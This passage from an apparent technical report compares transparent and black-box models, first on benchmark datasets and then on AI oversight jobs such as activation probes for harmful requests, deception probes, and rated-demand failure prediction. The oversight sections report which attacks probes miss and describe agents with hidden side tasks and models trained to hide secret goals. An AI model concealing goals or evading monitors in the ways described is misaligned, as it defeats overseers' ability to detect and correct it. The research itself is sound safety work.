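Ten of the 13 tasks have a closed list of answers, and their gaps range from zero to very large, so a closed list predicts little by itself. The amount of data doesn't predict the gap well either. Six thousand questions were enough for a 27-point gap, while FICO's analysts found almost no gap with millions of credit files. Noisier tasks don't always have smaller gaps. Counting words nearly matches a language model at identifying a paper's field, which involves little noise, and language models are far ahead at writing, even though many different words could reasonably come next.

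Meaningful inputs best separate the tasks with little or no accuracy gap from the rest. All six ties and near-ties have them, and all three tasks without them have a gap. But they are not sufficient, because word-count models do badly on questions even though words are meaningful. Interactions seem to explain this, since the same words in a different order can form a different question. This reasoning is partly circular, however, because the usual evidence for strong interactions is that an additive model did badly.

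The two rows on cause of death cover nearly the same task, but one gap is zero and the other is 20 points. The first comparison used Tariff as its transparent model and the second used InSilicoVA. That choice probably accounts for part of the difference, and features of the task can't explain that part.

Thirteen hand-picked cases are also too few to choose between explanations. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and 13 tasks cover at most 13 of them, so many rules would fit the table equally well.

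### Known causes and forecasts

The rule that transparent models suit classifying known causes and fail at forecasting holds for at most five of the first 12 tasks in the table, if we extend "known causes" to any known category. Tariff's tie with a random forest and the neural networks' lead on hurricanes both fit the rule.

The rule has counterexamples in both directions. Predicting life outcomes is forecasting, yet a four-input regression nearly matched the best submissions. Recognizing a bird is classification from a closed list, but no model that a person can read in full comes close to a neural network's accuracy. Limiting the rule to causes in the strict sense doesn't help, because almost all the evidence would then come from verbal autopsy, where the results conflict.

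The rule fails because the accuracy gap depends on how much information the inputs contain about the answer, and in what form, rather than on whether the answer lies in the future. The surveys miss much of what shapes a teenager's life, while weather records cover most of what determines a storm's path, and a photograph usually shows everything needed to identify the bird.

### How the gap varies across benchmark datasets

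*The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, which Goethals and colleagues published in 2022, measured the gap on 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large versions of simpler models. The transparent models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. For each dataset, the researchers took the best model of each kind and calculated

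cost of comprehensibility = (black box's F1 − transparent model's F1) / higher of the two

The black box won on 62 of the 90 datasets. The accuracy gap was small on most datasets, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the transparent model was far ahead on a few others, so an average would describe few of the datasets well. The limit of seven made the test hard for transparent models, and the study included no GAM.

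Other studies find that gaps are often small. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) tested scorecards with weights between −3 and 3 and at most ten inputs on 22 datasets, and concluded that they trailed more complex models by less than many people might expect. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) used 44 datasets with at most 500 rows each. Logistic regression came within 3% of the best complex method's AUC on 55% of them.

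The way researchers express an accuracy gap can make it look less important than it is. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, David Hand (2006) compared a linear classifier with the best method he could find for each dataset. The linear classifier achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common answer. Suppose guessing is wrong 50% of the time, the linear classifier 6% and the best method 1%. The linear classifier then achieves 44/49, or about 90%, of the possible improvement, but makes six times as many mistakes as the best method.

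### Properties linked to the gap

Goethals and colleagues then used a regression to look for dataset properties that explained the accuracy gap, and five were statistically significant. The gap was larger when a straight boundary separated the two classes poorly, as we would expect if black boxes gain from fitting curves and interactions. It was smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, because irrelevant data lowered the black boxes' scores more than the interpretable models'.

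The second result supports the theory that noise helps simple models match black boxes. The paper's closing advice is to try a black box when noise is high and the data need complex modeling, although its own regression links noise to a smaller accuracy gap. The researchers call their analysis relatively simple, and they did not check whether the five properties could predict the gap on new datasets.

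In *Random forest versus logistic regression*, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) compared just those two methods in a larger test on 243 datasets. The random forest's AUC was on average 0.041 higher than logistic regression's. Its lead in accuracy tended to grow with the number of inputs (rank correlation 0.33) but was almost unrelated to the number of rows (−0.03).

Datasets with many inputs may also differ from others in other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment on one medical dataset with 11,183 rows and seven inputs. They repeatedly deleted random inputs or rows and refitted both models. Logistic regression was more accurate with few inputs, but the forest overtook it as the number of inputs grew. The difference stayed fairly stable when they deleted rows. This is better evidence than a correlation, though it comes from one dataset. The rank correlation of 0.33 is also too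 weak to guide the choice of model for a particular dataset, and a GAM might have removed much of the forest's lead.

### Predicting difficulty instead of the gap

Billa and colleagues (2026) addressed a different question in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest study of transparent models. They ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets (137 for regression and 79 for classification). They described each dataset with properties such as its size, how closely the best single input tracks the outcome, and how far the data depart from a straight-line relationship, then trained a random forest to predict results from these properties.

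The properties explained 64% of the variation in the average score across methods for regression (R² = 0.64), but only 28% for classification. They also helped predict which of two regression methods would do better, unless the two were very similar. They rarely helped with this in classification, so Billa and colleagues advise analysts with a classification task to try several models.

An average score measures how difficult a dataset is, not how much more accurate a black box would be. Life outcomes and bird photographs are both difficult for a small decision tree, but a black box does much better only on the photographs. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, so even their good results for regression don't show when a black box would be more accurate.

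Datasets also differ in difficulty much more than good models differ in accuracy. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), each model's AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across datasets. On the real-world datasets, the average AUCs of the four interpretable methods were within 0.01 of each other. A property that predicts difficulty well may therefore be little help in choosing a model.

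Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, studied gaps between families of models using results for the 51 TabArena datasets. They tested 277 dataset properties in two ways. First, they looked for correlations with the gap that remained significant after correcting for the number of properties tested. Then they held out one dataset at a time and used the others to predict which family would win on it. The table compares these predictions with always choosing the family that had won more often.

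| Comparison | Always choose the usual winner | All 277 properties | The one property that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks or tree-based models | 54.9% | 47.1% | None survived |
| Foundation models or older methods | 78.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6 | 51.0% | 45.1% | 76.5% |

No dataset property gave useful guidance on choosing between model families. The only success was in choosing between two foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6. TabICLv2 tended to do better when the columns repeated much of the same information. In a supporting experiment with artificial data, adding hundreds of unrelated columns hurt TabICLv2 more than TabPFN-2.6. The 76.5% figure is probably too high because the researchers selected the property using all 51 datasets, including each one they later held out.

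Herre and colleagues also didn't compare transparent models with black boxes. They grouped the EBM with XGBoost and random forests, and logistic regression with the older methods. Their result is a reason to be cautious when searching for properties that predict the accuracy gap, but it doesn't establish whether any exist.

### Why the searches may fail

Poor tuning can make dataset properties seem to predict which type of model will perform better when they don't. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found several properties that seemed to predict whether neural networks or tree-based models would perform better. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, repeated the analysis on 36 of the datasets with better-tuned models. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the performance difference.

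| Property | Original tuning | More tuning | More tuning and cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rows per input | 0.73 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Typical correlation between inputs and outcome | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Size of the rarest class | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The original study's correlation of −0.90 nearly vanished. That study had limited tuning time, which hurt neural networks more than trees, so the task features it measured apparently predicted where a badly tuned network would fail. The same could happen when comparing transparent models with black boxes if researchers tune one side more carefully.

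Testing many properties on few datasets can also produce spurious correlations. Knauer and colleagues calculated 3,932 properties for their 44 datasets and picked out the ten most strongly correlated with each complex method's lead over logistic regression. For tools that automatically choose and combine models, most of the ten measured how complicated the dataset was, which is plausible. But even if none of the 3,932 properties were related to the lead, about 197 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and about four would pass at 0.1%.

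Even a single property needs many datasets. Couronné and colleagues give a formula for the number needed to detect an average difference δ between two methods:

M ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference across datasets. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. In their own results σ was 0.088 for AUC, so detecting an average gap of 0.02 would take about 152 datasets. Detecting a gap that is 0.02 larger in one half of the datasets than in the other would take four times as many, about 608. With 51 datasets, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the halves only if it were at least about 0.07. Models that are closer in accuracy would probably have a smaller σ and need fewer datasets.

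The standard properties also don't capture what an expert knows about the inputs. For example, a table of monthly bills and a table of late-payment counts derived from them might both have 24 columns and similar correlations, even though only the second suits a scorecard.

Benchmarks of ordinary tables also contain few tasks with pixels or raw recordings, so these studies have little variation in whether each input is meaningful, the feature that best sorts the 13 cases. They could miss its effect even if it were the most important feature.

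### Fitting both kinds of model

Several of the more useful properties are themselves the results of small models. To find out how far data depart from a straight line, Billa and colleagues fit a linear regression and measure its error. An analyst who does that has already begun a more direct test, which is to fit a transparent model and a black box and look at the gap:

1. Choose the score, the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and a way of splitting the data that matches the intended use, such as testing on later years.
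2. Fit a logistic regression with binned inputs and an EBM.
3. Fit a strong black box to the same training data. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest trying 100 settings of LightGBM with five-fold cross-validation. A tabular foundation model is a good second choice.
4. Compare the scores on the same test cases, and check how much the gap varies between splits.
5. If the gap matters, look for its source in the cases where the models disagree, and try to add what is missing to the transparent model.

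Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, automated part of the last step. They used SHAP to find the most important pairwise interactions in a random forest and added them to a logistic regression. On a dataset about interacting genes, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the forest had 0.80. With the added interactions, logistic regression reached 0.85. On a diabetes dataset, both models had an AUC of 0.83 and adding interactions made no difference, which suggests that logistic regression had not been missing any important ones.

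The genetics example is unusually favorable. Across 277 datasets, Levy and O'Malley found that when the random forest's AUC was 0.10 higher than logistic regression's, adding interactions typically raised the regression's AUC by only about 0.016. The improved regression still beat the forest on 61 of the datasets. Their method didn't add curves, as an EBM would have, so a better transparent model might have closed more of the gap.

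A tie in this test applies only to the inputs and conditions the analyst tried. It can't show what would happen if a bank added raw transaction histories or a hospital changed its treatments. With a few hundred cases, the test may also be too imprecise to distinguish a tie from a gap that matters. An analyst who tries dozens of models and reports the highest test score will overstate the best model's accuracy, so the final comparison needs data that wasn't used to choose the models.

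A gap in the quick version of the test can also be misleading, because the transparent model receives far less expert work than FICO's scorecards did. If an EBM fitted in an afternoon is less accurate than LightGBM, better inputs might still close the gap, but the analyst can find out only by building those inputs and giving them to both models.

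## Which oversight jobs transparent models could do

People who oversee AI systems also have to predict whether a conversation is dangerous, whether a system will get a question right and whether a new model is safe to release. Like verbal autopsy, some of these jobs have a fixed list of possible answers and plenty of labelled examples. Researchers have tested simple models on two such jobs, flagging known kinds of harm and predicting success at a task. For most other oversight jobs, we can only infer how well simple models would do from their results on similar tasks elsewhere.

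### Linear probes

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes these numbers as inputs and computes

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. If a model has three activations, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0, and the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, with b = −1, the score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The logistic function converts this score to a risk of 62%. An analyst finds the weights by fitting a logistic regression to texts already labeled, for example, "harmful" or "harmless".

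A probe's calculation is simple, but its inputs are opaque. Anyone reading a scorecard knows what a missed payment is, but activation number 1,417 has no agreed meaning, so nobody can interpret its weight. Like the hybrids for medical images, a probe adds a simple final step to a network whose workings nobody can follow. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra compute. The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token.

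McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations where a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used activations from Llama 3.3 70B and training examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical transcripts and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91, similar to that of language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed about a millionth of the computation. A probe that weighted all tokens equally worked almost as well as one that learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

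A high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at the strict cut-offs a busy service would need. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. Out of a million conversations, the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and the language model would catch 550, each with about 10,000 false alarms. The researchers advise against using either alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest running the probe on everything and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. This combination often matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a third to a half of the compute.

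Some of the probe's mistakes look like those of a word-count classifier. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also failed on prompts that used ethical language for unethical ends, such as "responsible money laundering". The researchers found these errors by writing tricky prompts, since reading the weights would not have revealed them.

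### Cyberattack requests in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared many probe designs with language models instructed to do the same job. The table shows a plain linear probe, the more complex probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards.

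| Measure | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks: short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks: very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks: requests hidden in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
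| Weighted error over all tests | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare compared with ordinary requests.

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. These prompts contain about 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code, so a 200-token harmful request makes up about 0.02% of the average. Taking the highest running average instead reduces the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then raises false alarms on 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network, computes a weighted average for every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest one. This solves most of the problem, but the calculation is less transparent than the linear probe's simple weighted sum.

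In their main results, Kramár and colleagues report the two lowest weighted errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they say at one point that their probes outperform language models. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the selected probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

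### False statements and hidden tasks

Probes can also look for deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used linear probes for this, and McKenzie and colleagues describe the results as reliable across diverse datasets. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on a much larger collection of 163,016 transcripts. Each transcript's label records whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model had reason to believe was false, usually because something earlier in the conversation contradicts it.

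They tested the probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary job and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "no" with its score for "yes". In one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor. With false alarms on 1% of steps, the best probe for one agent caught at least 25 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor using the large model Kimi K3.

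The language-model monitors saw only the agents' actions, so monitors that also read the agents' written reasoning might have done better. On most of the larger models, linear probes were within 0.05 AUC of the other probes, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 while two probes with more complex designs scored 0.98. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may still be a problem in real use.

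Activations can also provide information that the text lacks. The researchers tested models that they or others had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. A model with a secret goal and a model without one can give the same denial, so a classifier that reads only the text can't tell which is lying. Probes that read the activations separated lies from honest denials with an AUC of at least 0.90 on five of eight such models, but only 0.63 on one. These probes were small transformers, so the result provides little evidence about transparent readouts. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring how much more likely it was to answer "yes" than "no" was much simpler and worked about as well.

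### Probes with named features

One way to make a probe more readable is to replace the activations it uses with named features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A probe could then be a short list of points, such as three for a feature named "mentions weapons" and two for "asks for instructions".

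Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging grammar. They compared logistic regressions fitted to 16 or 128 features with five standard methods that used the raw activations. The feature-based regressions won on only 2.2% of the datasets. They did not help even when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong, conditions where a few meaningful features might have prevented overfitting.

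The names were also unreliable. One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. Another identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who trusted the name would misunderstand what the feature's value measured, as with concept leakage in image models.

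Named features did help the researchers find errors in the data. On a task of telling human text from ChatGPT's, one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation. It worked because the AI texts in that dataset ended with a period more often. But the researchers later found the same pattern with an ordinary probe, by running it on millions of tokens of other text and looking at what scored highest.

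In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help people predict what a model will do. They trained 720 small language models to make decisions by following hidden decision trees with one to four inputs. A language model acting as the auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, then predicted others. The results below are for models with no training in explaining themselves.

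| Information or method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| With circuit tracing, which maps how features affect each other | 73.3% |
| With relevance patching, which estimates each input's effect on the output | 79.7% |
| Vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions | 77.1% |

Only measurements of each input's effect on the decision helped reliably. The vote among trees did slightly better than the language model without tools, even though it used no information from inside the model, but it had an unfair advantage because it assumed that the hidden rule was a tree. The experiment used models with two billion parameters and the features available for them, so better features or larger models might give different results.

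### Translating activations into text

AI companies have recently put more effort into monitoring than into complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

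Reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on written reasoning.

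According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic has trained Claude to produce such translations. Monitors based on these tools already run in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

These translations are post-hoc explanations, so a fluent sentence could misdescribe the activity behind it. One advantage over probes is that a translation might include something nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe measures a single property that an analyst chose in advance. But a free-form description of activity that has no agreed meaning is harder to check than a probe, whose error rate an analyst can measure on labelled examples.

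### Predicting success from rated demands

A hospital that uses a language model would like to know which questions it will get wrong before anyone relies on the answers. An average benchmark score can't say, because it gives the same estimate for every question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead predict success from a description of each question. Their method has four steps:

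1. Write a rubric for each of 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each rubric defines levels from 0 to 5 and gives examples.
2. Have a language model rate every question on all 18 demands, and add a score from 0 to 100 for how hard the answer is to guess.
3. Run an AI system on the questions and record which ones it answers correctly.
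4. Fit a model that predicts success from the 19 numbers.

A puzzle about where a character will look for an object that someone has secretly moved might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring how AI systems tend to behave, reports 289,944 such ratings for the 16,108 questions. GPT-4o produced them, according to *Scales++* (2025), so the inputs here also come from a black box. Unlike an activation, though, a rating has a written definition, and a person who disagrees with it can apply the rubric and change it.

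Zhou and colleagues predicted the results of 15 language models. Their main predictor was a random forest, a black box despite its readable inputs. They also tried an ordinary logistic regression on the same ratings. The two other black boxes used the text of the questions. One was a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate language models. In the last two columns, the training data left out whole tasks or whole benchmarks.

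| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on ratings | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Random forest on ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Random forest on word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, logistic regression trails the best black box by 0.04. On new benchmarks, it overtakes the fine-tuned language model but still trails the random forest that uses the same ratings. Named demands therefore help mainly when the questions change, probably because the rubrics mean the same thing in every benchmark, while patterns in wording do not carry over. The ratings also give better-calibrated predictions. On new benchmarks, logistic regression's estimated chances of success are off by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned language model.

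The averages combine results that differ by kind of AI system. On new benchmarks, logistic regression beat the fine-tuned language model for all nine systems that answered without step-by-step reasoning, but lost for four of the six reasoning systems. For OpenAI's o1, one of those four, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.607, against 0.704 for the language model. Zhou and colleagues think their question set has too few very hard questions to show where the strongest systems fail.

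The logistic regression was untuned and had no nonlinear or interaction terms, so an EBM might close some of the remaining gap. A model with fewer inputs might also be enough. With only six of the ratings, the random forest's AUC was 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks, close to its results with all 19 inputs.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a formula that needs no fitted predictor. They define a system's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, then compute

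chance of meeting demand i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability_i − demand_i)))

A system with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning has an 88% chance of meeting a demand of 2 and a 27% chance of meeting a demand of 5. The formula combines the chances for all the demands with the guessing score, using an average that gives extra weight to low values. For GPT-4o, it had an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.852 for logistic regression, but its predicted chances were off by 13 percentage points on average. The formula could help someone see which demand is likely to cause a failure, but its percentages need correcting.

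Part of the predictive power comes from something other than reasoning or knowledge demands. A random forest with just three inputs, which measured how unusual the question was, how much material it contained and how easy its answer was to guess, had an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. Most of the questions have short answers that are easy to grade, and few involve an agent taking actions, so the results don't show whether rated demands would predict failures in a software project that takes an agent all day.

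### Scoring answers by named criteria

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which scores its answers. The reward model is usually a large network fitted to pairs of answers, where people have chosen the better one in each pair. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is the score for each answer. A more transparent version would rate answers on named criteria and add up the ratings:

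r = Σ w_k c_k

Here c_k is the rating on criterion k and w_k is its weight. In this invented example, the weights are 3 for correctness, 1 for clarity and −2 for flattery.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The formula gives an 87% chance that people prefer answer A. If people in the training data had liked flattery, the fitted weight for flattery might have been +1 instead. The scores would then be 3.3 and 3.5, slightly favoring the less accurate answer. A developer could see the positive weight and change it, as a hospital could with the asthma term in a pneumonia model. In an opaque reward model, the same preference could go unnoticed.

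We can only infer whether such a model could match an opaque one in accuracy. People often disagree about which answer is better, and such noise tends to narrow the gap between simple and complex models. Logistic regression also did fairly well with a language model's ratings in Zhou and colleagues' study. But criteria interact, since clarity matters little in a wrong answer. A list of criteria could also leave out something important, as Butler and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about news articles apparently did.

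The ratings would probably come from a language model, so a reader could check the weights but not how the model produced a rating of 0.6 for correctness. A system in training can also change in ways that make any monitor or reward model less accurate, so developers would need to keep checking the ratings against human judgments.

### Six oversight jobs compared

The next table applies the lessons from other fields to six oversight jobs. "Tested" means experiments have compared a simple readout with black boxes on that job. "Inferred" means the judgment is based on the job's similarity to tasks with known results.

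| Job | Fixed list of answers | Labelled examples | Likely role for a simple model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging listed harms | Yes | Many | First filter, with a language model for uncertain cases | Tested |
| Predicting failures | Yes | Many | Useful estimate for short questions, less accurate than the best black box | Tested |
| Sorting incidents | Mostly | Some | Sorting routine reports that use a standard form | Inferred |
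| Applying release thresholds | Yes | Not needed | The whole decision rule | Inferred |
| Judging novel plans | Sometimes | Few | Checklist that sends a plan to a reviewer | Inferred |
| Forecasting new risks | No | None | Base rates and simple trends | Inferred |

**Sorting incidents.** A company or regulator might sort reports of AI failures into categories such as unauthorized access, leaked data and false claims of finished work. A model that counts words in free-text reports could separate these topics but would often confuse who did what. A standard form would help, as it does in verbal autopsy, by recording specific answers, such as whether the agent had permission. A scorecard for each category could then add up the answers. The scorecards would still force a new kind of incident into an existing category, so the form would need a way to send unfamiliar cases to a person.

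Finding the cause of an incident is harder than categorizing it. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. A form completed after the incident is unlikely to contain this information.

**Applying release thresholds.** A release rule can be a short list of conditions. For example, a company might withhold a model if it completes more than half of a set of dangerous tasks, or if outside testers find a way around its safeguards. Such a rule can be readable without losing accuracy because it states a decision people have already made. The uncertainty is in the measurements. With 200 tasks and a true success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a test can't reliably distinguish a model at 48% from one at 52%. A model's score also depends on which tasks are in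 the test. Zhou and colleagues' ability levels are meant to depend less on that choice, so they might make better thresholds than average scores, but the study didn't test this use.

**Judging novel plans.** An AI agent may propose a plan that nobody has seen before, and someone has to decide whether to allow it. A checklist can cover whether the plan spends money, deletes files or contacts outsiders, but the danger often lies in a combination of steps. Copying a file to a public folder is usually harmless, and so is opening a file of passwords, but doing both with the same file is dangerous. A plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps, and the wording of each step can change what a pair means. Additive models tend to do badly under these conditions.

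Human judgments would also be noisy training labels. *DelegationBench* (2026) asked three people to decide, for 156 scenarios, whether an AI agent should act, ask, make a request or refuse. Their agreement was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.54 when the only question was whether the agent should act or do something else. A simple model trained on these labels might match a black box, but partly because neither could predict such inconsistent judgments well. For either to do better, people would first need to agree on what the agent should do.

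**Forecasting new risks.** A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, such as cyberattack requests. A new risk has no such examples, and people may not have anticipated it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the concepts to monitor in advance could leave blind spots. A simple model can still extend a trend, such as the number of reported break-ins by AI agents each month, or give the base rate of serious incidents after past releases, but neither would show what form the next incident will take.
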